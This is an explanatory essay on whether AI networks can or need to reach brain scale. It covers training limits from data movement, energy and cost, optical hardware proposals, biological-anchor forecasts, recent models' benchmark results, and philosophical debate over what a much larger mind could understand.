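Moving the parameters is a bigger problem than storing them, because the computer has to send each one from memory to the processor every time it uses it. Each transfer uses energy, and the processor does no work while it waits for data. Wright and colleagues write that data movement typically accounts for most of the energy modern AI uses.

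Engineers reduce this data movement by doing as much arithmetic as possible with each number once it arrives. To multiply two tables of numbers, each with d rows and d columns, a chip performs about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains. The chip therefore performs about 2,000 operations for each number it moves when d is 3,000, but only about 200 when d is 300. Spreading a training run over more chips gives each one smaller tables to multiply, so beyond some number of chips, they spend much of their time waiting for data.

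### How many chips can share a training run?

Developers split the work in several ways at once. They give chips different pieces of text, different layers or different slices of the same layer, and in a mixture of experts they can also give chips different experts. For Falcon-180B, which has 180 billion parameters, the developers made 64 copies of the network, divided each copy into eight groups of layers and cut every layer into eight slices, which took 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Chips that share a layer have to exchange results after every one or two multiplications.

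Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how far this approach could go if a training run on H100 chips had to finish within three months. For dense networks, efficiency begins to fall at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, enough to train about 15 trillion parameters. Larger runs are possible, up to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, or 400 trillion parameters, but the chips sit idle for more and more of the time. Beyond that, delays in communication and computing make it impossible to finish in time, even with more chips.

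Extra chips can't help because some steps have to happen in order. A network adjusts its parameters after each batch of text and can't start on the next batch until it has finished. With 20N tokens in batches of B tokens, there are 20N/B adjustments. For each one, the calculation goes forward through all n layers and then back, with two multiplications per layer in each direction, or 4n in total. If each takes at least a time t, the whole run lasts at least

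80 × N × n × t ÷ B

Epoch AI assumes 120 layers, a delay of 9 microseconds and batches of 4 million tokens. With these values, the minimum training time is 25 days for 10^14 parameters, eight months for 10^15 and 68 years for 10^17. The three-month deadline is commercial. Runs rarely last longer than six months because the chips and methods become outdated, and Epoch AI thinks the trend towards longer runs could end around 2027. A developer willing to wait eight months could get past the limit at 10^15 parameters, but no developer would wait the 68 years needed for 10^17.

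About half of the 9 microseconds is the time a chip needs for even a very small multiplication. The speed of light accounts for little of the delay, since a signal crosses a 100-metre building in half a microsecond. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think engineers could reduce the total tenfold at most with anything like present technology. Delays have also improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of chip performance.

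Larger batches would help more, because training would require fewer adjustments to the network. Beyond a certain batch size, adding more text to each batch brings diminishing returns, but this size seems to increase as networks improve. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that it increases faster than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed, which raises the limit on efficient training from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, enough to train a dense network of 10^14 parameters. In the most optimistic case Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider, the limit set by delays rises to 3 × 10^36 FLOP, two and a half times what a dense network of 10^17 parameters needs.

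All of these limits are extrapolations far beyond any training run so far. In 2024 Epoch AI expected training runs to reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in about three years. The largest run on its public list still used only a fortieth of that compute, so nobody has yet tested where efficiency begins to fall.

### A brain-scale network on a supercomputer

In 2022, Chinese researchers described software for training very large networks on an existing Sunway supercomputer, using more than 37 million processor cores (Ma, He and Qiu, *BAGUALU*). They measured over 10^18 operations per second with a model of 14.5 trillion parameters. They also reported that the system "has the capability" to train a model with 174 trillion parameters, which they compared to the number of synapses in a human brain.

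Running an untrained network through some training steps shows only that the machine has enough memory and that the software works. The Star's *China supercomputer achieves global first with ‘brain-scale’ AI model* (2022) overstated this, reporting that the machine had run a model "as sophisticated as a human brain". At 10^18 operations per second, training a dense network of 174 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 115,000 years. With 4% of the parameters active and 20 tokens for each active one, it would still take about 180 years. The project is not known to have produced a fully trained network of that size.

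### A network made of glass

Wright and colleagues propose avoiding the need to move parameters by building them permanently into a material. Their main example is a long block of glass in which each parameter is a region about a micrometre across. Manufacturing fixes the region's refractive index, which determines how much it slows light. Pulses of light carry the input into one end, the regions bend and mix the light as it passes, and detectors at the other end read the result. Weak pulses would perform only one large multiplication. Stronger pulses change how the glass responds to light, which could supply the more complicated steps that a deep network needs.

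The table gives their estimates for a single pass through the network, compared with the same pass on present AI chips.

| Parameters | Size of the glass | Energy, glass | Energy, AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 1 mm × 1 mm × 1 m | 0.0001 joules | 1 joule |
| 10^15 | 1 cm × 1 cm × 10 m | 0.001 joules | 1,000 joules |
| 10^18 | 10 cm × 10 cm × 100 m | 0.01 joules | 1 million joules |

By the same reasoning, 10^17 parameters would need about 0.11 cubic metres of glass. The energy grows slowly because nearly all of it goes into producing the light at one end and detecting it at the other, and a thousand times as many parameters require only ten times as many inputs and outputs.

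The device doesn't exist, and Wright and colleagues describe these as physics calculations rather than engineering designs. Their figures for the lasers, detectors and electronics around the glass could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. They also assume that very little light leaks out, which is less likely in a tube 100 metres long. They left electronic versions out of the comparison because those calculations depended so heavily on the assumptions. The nearest thing to a working example is a digital chip from the startup Taalas, with an 8-billion-parameter language model wired permanently into it. The chip runs about ten times faster than ordinary AI chips and uses about a tenth of the power, but a network of 10^17 parameters would be more than ten million times larger than the model it holds.

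Training is the biggest unsolved problem. The manufacturer has to know the value of every parameter before making the glass, so someone has to train the network first. The obvious way is to simulate the glass on an ordinary computer, which usually takes more computation than training an ordinary network of the same size. Wright and colleagues expect simulation to become impractical somewhere between 10^12 and 10^18 parameters. They suggest that finished devices could help design larger ones, or that some materials might adjust their own parameters in use.

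They also suggest connecting thousands of smaller devices and training only a digital "manager" that selects which ones to use. Small manufacturing differences would make each device behave slightly differently, and the manager could learn what each does best. This would be a cheap way to reach 10^15 parameters in total, but the count would be misleading, because a thousand nearly identical copies of one network store hardly more knowledge than one.

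### Physics, money and demand

No law of physics seems to forbid training a network of 10^17 parameters, but with present chips it would take an enormous amount of energy. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. At that efficiency, a training run of 1.2 × 10^36 FLOP would take about 2 × 10^24 joules, or roughly 3,000 years of the whole world's energy use. But present chips are far from the physical limit. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit at about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. If each operation erased a thousand bits, the same run would need at least 3.5 × 10^18 joules, or about 110 gigawatts for a year, which is two and a half times the power that AI data centres already use.

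Money is the tighter limit. Renting an H100 cost about $3.50 an hour in September 2024. At that price, with every chip at full speed, training the dense network of 10^14 parameters would cost $1.2 trillion. A network of 10^15 parameters would cost about a year of world economic output, and one of 10^17 about 10,000 years of it. Chips have been getting about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the cost of training the largest network would take more than 50 years to fall to $1 trillion.

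Mixtures of experts make some of these networks affordable. With 20 tokens per active parameter, training would cost about $1.9 billion for 10^14 parameters and $190 billion for 10^15. Actual costs would be a few times higher, since chips rarely run at full speed. Anthropic could still afford the smaller network, since it now spends nearly $40 billion a year on computing, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The larger one would strain any single company's budget and need nearly three times the estimated stock of high-quality text. A network of 10^17 parameters would still be unaffordable, at about $1,900 trillion.

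Electricity would not rule out the two smaller mixtures either. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that by 2030 a single site with 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a training run of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, and that a network of data centres across the United States could reach 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

Developers don't necessarily train the largest network they can afford. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI moved away from larger models in 2025. Its large model GPT-4.5 disappointed many users, and Epoch AI's Josh You believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5, released later that year, used less computation for pretraining. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when it also needed them for customers and experiments. Training existing models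 to reason gave similar gains for a small fraction of the cost. Transformer expected pretraining to grow again once companies had more chips and the cheaper improvements became harder to find.

A very large network would also be expensive to use. At the same rental price and full speed, computing a million tokens costs about 20 cents with K3 and would cost about $8 with a network of 10^14 parameters, 4% of them active. Many customers would pay that for better answers. A dense network of 10^17 parameters would cost about 19 cents per token, or nearly $100 for a page of 500 tokens. A company would pay that only for answers it couldn't get from a smaller network.

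## Must AI reach the size of a brain to match or exceed people?

AI does not need to reach brain scale if a smaller network can do the same work. For a long time, the brain was the only example of general intelligence, so forecasters used it to estimate how much computing AI would need. By late 2026, networks that were probably well below brain scale had helped to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics, but they still failed at much ordinary office work.

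### A forecast built on the brain

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to estimate when a developer could afford the computation to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra first estimated that a brain does about 10^15 FLOP per second, in line with Carlsmith's estimate. Engineers might produce a less efficient design than evolution did, so Cotra assumed that a transformative network would need roughly ten times as much computing, with a wide margin of error. That implied a network with roughly 10^14 parameters, the low end of brain scale.

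The next step is to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a network. Cotra used six estimates, called anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Computation needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Enough for a brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
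| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Genome | Enough for a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have performed since neurons evolved | 10% |

The other 10%, as Epoch AI explains, allows for the possibility that all six are far too low.

The anchors are far apart. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years, while Cotra put the total for evolution at around 10^41. The three horizon anchors differ in how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A chess player gets that feedback within an hour, but someone running a company may wait years. If feedback takes a day instead of a second, training takes 86,400 times as much computation.

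Finally, Cotra estimated how much computation developers could afford. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years, chips to get cheaper and spending to rise. The chance of transformative AI by a given year was then the chance that developers could afford the required computation by that year. In the 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra recalls that this came to about 15% by 2036 and 50% by about 2050, and moves the 50% date to about 2040.

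Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, defended the method while agreeing with most of the criticisms of it. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky treats the anchors as rough limits on when transformative AI might arrive. An earlier summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, argues that even without the details, we can see that developers will probably reach some of the report's more extreme amounts of computation this century. On this reading, the brain is a guide to how much computing is probably enough, and the method gives no reason to think that a smaller network would fail.

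### The argument that neurons are too complex

Some sceptics think Cotra's starting figure is far too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's favoured figure. An estimate that high requires counting much of what happens inside each neuron as necessary computation, along with the signals that cross its synapses. Carlsmith considered such high requirements unlikely.

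Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a demanding standard for "transformative AGI", which must do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour and be in use on a large scale. They list ten things that must all happen by 2043, from inventing the right algorithms to avoiding a major war, and multiply the probabilities to get 0.4%. They give the cost target the lowest probability of the ten, 16%. They estimate that computers are about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains, and that hardware will improve by at most two orders of magnitude within 15 years.

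The complexity of neurons affects the final probability less than we might expect. If we raise the 16% to 100% and leave the other nine steps alone, the final probability rises only to 2.5%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to produce a low one, but they defend each of their estimates.

Neither forecast has failed yet, since AI has not transformed the economy and 2043 is 17 years away. But brain-based estimates of cost now look too high. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) lists Kimi K3 at $15 per million tokens written. At 50 tokens per second, an hour of writing costs $2.70, plus a charge for the text the model reads. K3 performs about 10^13 FLOP per second at that speed, one ten-millionth of the lower of the two sceptics' figures for a brain. The sceptics could fairly reply that K3 falls short of doing nearly all human work,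 and that they had allowed for AI that is cheap but good at only some tasks. So the cost target is no longer the main obstacle for the jobs a model can do, but it is still unclear which jobs those are.

### What smaller networks can do

K3 is useful evidence because Moonshot published its size, which is at most 1/36 of brain scale. At its launch in July 2026, Artificial Analysis ran it through nine tests and gave it 57 points on an index that combines the results. That put it third, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and behind the two companies' newest models. The table compares it with other open models.

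| Model | Total parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 51 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 44 |

The largest model did best, but the smallest came second, with less than half the parameters of DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 beat its predecessor, K2.6, by 13 points, but we can't attribute that lead to size alone because K3 was also newer. Size probably helped K3 recall facts. It answered 46% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 33% for K2.6, which fits Li's finding that larger networks store more obscure facts. When K3 lacked the answer, however, it was more likely than K2.6 to give a wrong one.

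Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early test scores might overstate K3's reliability in real work. Artificial Analysis rates models on professional tasks by comparing their work in pairs, and it gave K3 a score of 1,668 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 1,760. If these ratings work like chess ratings, K3's work would be judged better than Fable 5's about 37% of the time. Both companies' leading models have improved since then.

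AI's most famous result so far came from a model of unknown size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had guided Claude's approach. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

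Training computation gives a rough idea of how large that model could be. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Training a network with N active parameters on 20 tokens per active parameter takes 120 × N² operations, so 10^26 FLOP would train a network with about 0.9 trillion active parameters. If the ratio of total to active parameters is the same as in K3, the network would have about 25 trillion total parameters, a quarter of the lower limit of brain scale. Developers often use more text than this for models they expect to run heavily, which would make the network smaller for the same amount of computation.

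According to a reply to backslashN, the model behind the proof may have been one of the exceptions, which could include Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. For a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest on Epoch AI's public list, the same calculation gives about 2 trillion active parameters and 55 trillion in total. This makes a brain-scale model unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because a network that used a smaller share of its parameters for each token could still reach 100 trillion.

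### Hinton's argument about connections

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggested in a 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review that GPT-4 might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. He said that language models had at most a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person.

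The comparison is a good reason to doubt that wide knowledge requires a brain-scale network. It is weaker evidence about learning algorithms, because the model has read at least 10,000 times as much text as a person encounters by adulthood. A language model has to fit trillions of tokens into fewer connections than a brain has, whereas a person has to learn from comparatively few words.

A rough calculation suggests that people have room to store more facts. If each word carries about 10 bits of information, a billion words come to 10^10 bits. Even the lowest estimate of the brain's storage, 2.5 × 10^13 bits, is 2,500 times that. So a person could have room for every word they ever heard and still know much less than GPT-4, because they hadn't heard enough words. The brain presumably uses most of its storage for other things, such as recognising faces and controlling movement, which a text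 model doesn't have to learn.

Hinton's argument is therefore about how much knowledge a network can fit into each connection. People still appear to learn more from each example than networks do, which may matter more in an unfamiliar job.

### Where present models fail

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred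 their own output to better work by people.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on about 21% each.

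Every known network is still smaller than a brain, but that can't explain most of these failures by the agents of 2025. The best score on the freelance projects rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, and no developer is known to have come near brain scale in that time.

Developers' choices about what to train for seem to explain more. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that after developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, progress sped up on other measures but not on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained models for such restricted conditions. Models may struggle to pick out a study's main finding for a similar reason. A program can check whether code runs, but it can't easily check whether a model has noticed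 what matters in a study, so models get less useful practice at this.

Memory is another likely cause. An employee's synapses change throughout a job, so after a year the employee knows which colleagues to ask and which mistakes the manager dislikes. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so what it learns about a particular job has to fit into its context window (the text it can take into account at once) or into notes it rereads later. K3's window holds a million tokens, about as much language as a person takes in over one to ten weeks, assuming they encounter 10^8 to 10^9 words in 20 years. More parameters would not by themselves let a model keep learning on the job.

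Size could still be part of the explanation. Larger networks learn more from the same text, so a brain-scale network might need fewer examples to pick up an unfamiliar task. Fable 5.2 also scored twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the freelance projects, and if Fable is the larger model, some of that lead may come from its size. To find out, a developer would have to train networks of very different sizes in the same way, give them the same memory and tools, and compare them on real jobs. No developer has published such a test near brain scale.

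### Better algorithms

Better algorithms are one substitute for size, because they achieve the same ability with less computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year. Few models have scores on all the same tests, so they first put models and tests on a common scale, on which a model's score depends on its ability and the test's difficulty. According to Epoch AI, they then combined the growth in ability with data on training computation to estimate how much of the growth came from computation and how much from software.

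This is much faster than Cotra assumed in 2020. Over three years, halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement by a factor of 2.3, while a sixfold fall each year reduces it by a factor of 216. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference is large enough to make the computation in Cotra's anchors look considerably easier to reach.

Kaplan likewise wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, describes a public contest that shows this kind of progress on fixed hardware. Contestants train a small language model to a set level of accuracy on eight H100 chips as quickly as they can. The record fell from 45 minutes to less than three in about a year. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, which are much larger models, later adopted Muon,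 a method of adjusting parameters that came out of the contest.

However, algorithms and scale aren't fully separate. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In his invented example, switching to a mixture of experts saves 10% of the effort at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer that never did larger runs would miss most of that gain. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test new algorithms.

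Better algorithms also improve reasoning more than knowledge, as Li's results on obscure facts suggest. So a developer who wants a model to know more still has to make it larger or let it look things up.

### Longer reasoning

A network can also make up for its smaller size by working on a problem for longer. K3 has 93 layers, so it can perform only 93 stages of calculation before it produces a token. But each token becomes part of the input for the next one. If K3 writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, it can use the same parameters to perform 93,000 stages in sequence, each able to build on earlier results.

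Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the gain from reasoning training for OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length. It fitted a curve relating pretraining computation to scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Based on that curve, an ordinary model would need about nine times as much pretraining computation as GPT-4o, o1's non-reasoning counterpart, to match o1. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also found that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models began to appear.

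Each further gain from longer reasoning takes more computation than the last. OpenAI's charts for o1 show accuracy rising in nearly a straight line, but each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computation instead of adding to it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people misread such charts. On such a line, if ten times as much reasoning raises accuracy by five points, raising it by another five takes a hundred times the original amount.

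That can still take little computation compared with training a larger network. In October 2026 OpenAI released new results on open mathematical problems from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of the approximately 4,000 problems the company tried, with full solutions to 63% of the 372. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this is 1 to 20 million tokens.

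OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but we can estimate its computation for different sizes. If it used as many active parameters as K3, 20 million tokens would take 4 × 10^18 FLOP. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second would perform that many operations in about 70 minutes. If the model had ten times as many active parameters, the brain would need half a day. Human mathematicians had often spent far longer than that on these problems. So the model didn't succeed by doing more arithmetic than a person could, at least while it was solving them.

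### Many copies

A developer can also run many copies of one network at once. OpenAI used swarms of 10,000 agents for earlier mathematical work, according to Leech and colleagues. If 10,000 copies of K3 each wrote 50 tokens per second, together they would perform about 10^17 FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's range for one brain. They would still contain no more knowledge than one K3, since every copy has the same parameters.

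Copies are most useful when the work divides into parts that can each be checked reliably. Mathematics suits them well because thousands of agents can try different approaches to a proof, and a program such as Lean can reject every attempt that contains an error. The group succeeds even if only one attempt in a thousand does.

Epoch AI's research tasks had no such checker. A thousand copies could have written a thousand draft reports, but someone would still have had to choose the best, and the models tested were poor judges of their own work. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them can pick a wrong answer. On such tasks, a larger or better-trained network may achieve more than more copies would.

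### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Reasoning and copies improve what a finished network can do. We can look at pretraining loss, a model's loss before any further training, to see whether the underlying networks are getting better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's abilities come from learning to predict a very large amount of data, and that the other methods mainly put this intelligence to use.

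Loss was measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40%, and the later model gave it 47%.

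Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, so this is strong evidence that ability can grow greatly while the underlying network hardly improves.

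The cause of the faster fall in 2026 is less clear. A network's loss normally improves more slowly as the network grows, so steady growth in size should not have produced an acceleration. Better algorithms could have, but a forum post, *gw's Shortform* (2026), gives a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If OpenAI then trained several larger models in quick succession, two years of delayed progress would show up within months.

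Size could account for much of the change under that explanation. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper gives a rule that doubling a network lowers its loss by 5%. At that rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about three and a half doublings, or a network 11 times as large. This is only a guide, because the rule came from much smaller networks and a different kind of text. The measurements are also open to question. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits the set of test code is small, and that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

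Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs. Separating the effect of model size from that of the amount of data would also require each model's number of parameters. OpenAI has published neither the computation nor the parameter counts. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to that range in five or six months.

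## What could a mind far larger than a human's do that people cannot?

Pachocki expects lower losses to bring new abilities, but we can't predict from a loss what those abilities would be. A much larger mind might do what people already do, only faster and with more information. Or it might have ideas that no person could follow, even with a patient explanation. Nobody has built such a mind, so the main positions rest on general arguments about computation and on what existing brains and networks can do.

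### Processes with no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who created the Wolfram Language, asks in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) what a mind could do with 100 trillion neurons, roughly a thousand times as many as a person has. He begins with a limit that applies to minds of every size.

Many processes have a shortcut. If a lamp switches between red and green every second, we can find its colour after a million seconds by noting that a million is even. Wolfram has studied processes that seem to have no shortcut. In one kind, a row of black and white cells changes at each step, and each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its neighbours. Some of these rules produce such irregular patterns that, he argues, the only general way to find the row after a million steps is to work out every row before it. He calls this computational irreducibility. A larger computer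 would still have to work through every step, though a faster one would finish sooner.

Wolfram thinks the world is full of irreducible processes. Brains can cope with them because even these processes contain regularities, which he calls pockets of reducibility. For example, people can predict that water in a kettle will boil even though they can't calculate the path of every molecule. On this view, a word such as "boil" or a law of physics describes one pocket and leaves out the rest. A larger brain could keep track of more pockets at once, so it would have more concepts and could combine them in longer and more abstract ways.

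### Words, nested phrases and moving parts

Human languages typically have about 30,000 common words. Wolfram asks whether the size of our brains sets that number, and whether larger brains could manage millions. Artificial networks already form millions of internal patterns that behave somewhat like concepts, most of which have no name in any language. With more words, speakers could say in one word what now takes a phrase, much as specialists do with jargon. But the language would take longer to learn, and speakers would find it harder to express something slightly different from what each word means.

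The link between vocabulary and brain size is a guess. A word is useful for communication only if other people know it, so the number of common words may depend on how long people can spend learning them and what they need to talk about. Jargon lets a society use far more words than any one member knows.

Understanding more deeply nested phrases would require more working memory, the information a person can keep in mind and use at once. Adults can hold about five to seven items. In "The key the man the dog bit dropped was mine", the reader has to remember the key and the man until reaching their verbs. One more level gives "The key the man the dog the child fed bit dropped was mine", which is grammatical, but most people lose track of it. Wolfram expects a larger brain to cope with deeper nesting. However, "The child fed the dog that bit the man who dropped my key" has the same meaning and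 is easy to follow. Extra working memory would therefore make new ideas possible only if some ideas can't be reworded like this.

Wolfram's example about moving parts is less convincing. He says that people can fly helicopters but never managed to control quadcopters, which have four rotors, until computers did most of the controlling. But a few pilots flew four-rotor machines in the 1920s, though with great difficulty. The computer that steadies a modern quadcopter is far simpler than a brain, so pilots probably lack fast reactions rather than neurons. Millipedes are a better example, since their brains seem to support only a couple of patterns of leg movement. Wolfram suggests that researchers could use artificial networks to test whether larger brains can control more moving parts.

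### Higher abstractions

A larger mind might be able to work at higher levels of abstraction than people can. Mathematicians build abstractions on top of one another, going from numbers to variables that can stand for any number, then to functions, and then to spaces of functions. Programming has similar layers. Wolfram's language has a command that applies any operation repeatedly. Using it to double 1 three times, for example, gives 1, 2, 4, 8. In Wolfram's experience, people need months or years of particular cases before they are comfortable with such commands, and then they can move up only one level at a time. He suspects that going higher depends partly on education and partly on the capacity of the brain. He also expects a larger mind to notice analogies between distant subjects, because no person can now learn more than a small part of what humanity knows.

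A larger mind would still have to run an irreducible process on a computer to learn its outcome, as people already do. Wolfram suspects that some abstractions are beyond every brain-like system, meaning one that turns a great deal of input into a single stream of decisions. His example is combinators, a notation that builds even addition out of a few very abstract operations. He also thinks larger brains of the same kind would find much the same basic laws of physics.

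Most of Wolfram's account of larger minds is conjecture, and he often marks it with "I suspect" or "my guess". It also relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, an unproven hypothesis that almost any system above a low threshold can perform computations as sophisticated as any other's. His claim that larger minds would still face limits is better supported, because a process with no shortcut has none for a larger mind either. His suggestion that language becomes possible somewhere between a cat's number of neurons and a person's is weaker, since an elephant has three times as many neurons as a person and nothing like human language.

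### Are people already universal?

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks people can in principle understand any idea. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he argues from the basic result in computer science that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A laptop could calculate a supercomputer's weather forecast, but it would finish too late for the forecast to be useful. Deutsch holds that the brain is also a universal computer, so its hardware limits only its speed and memory. People could add to both with whatever technology the larger mind used.

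The astronomer Martin Rees thinks that aliens might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that people can't, just as people understand quantum mechanics and apes can't. The physicist David Deutsch replies that if this understanding needed a special part of the brain, that part would work by computing which signals to send to the rest. An artificial device could compute the same signals, so a person with the device could understand what the aliens understand.

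Deutsch uses "in principle" broadly. He thinks even an ape could have a human intellect, but only if someone changed its brain neuron by neuron. He also accepts that some problems, such as certain puzzles about finding the shortest route through a list of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

More than one in five American adults can't do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and Patel asked whether they could come up with quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage, and that they lack knowledge and a culture that supplies it. When Patel raised the correlation between skull size and IQ, Deutsch answered that correlations turn up everywhere. This link also holds between siblings, so chance can't explain it, but it is weak enough that Deutsch could still be right that most of the difference between people has other causes.

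Other critics dispute the word "universal". *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that universal computers differ in what they can do in practice, because they differ in speed and memory. A commenter in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* adds that a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no person has. A person can't entertain a theory that is too large for their memory, so a limit on how much they can remember also limits the kinds of thoughts they can have.

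A dense network of 10^17 parameters performs about 2 × 10^17 operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation per second with pencil and paper would need more than six billion years to produce the same token, nearly half the age of the universe. The person would have followed the arithmetic without understanding the idea behind it.

Working memory holds only five to seven items, but this limits people less than it seems to, because each item can stand for something large. A mathematician can treat a whole theorem as one item and look up its proof when necessary. People also store intermediate results on paper. Nobody knows whether every idea can be represented by so few items.

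Deutsch and his critics could both be right, because he is describing what people could become with added hardware and they are describing what people can do now. But if people would need a larger mind's hardware to follow its ideas, its size gives it an advantage over people as they are.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Most people who try to imagine a mind smarter than a human's go blank after the idea that it would think faster, according to The Technium's *What Will Big Brains Do?*. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* goes further and distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide, summarises:

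- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is especially good at work that divides into parts.
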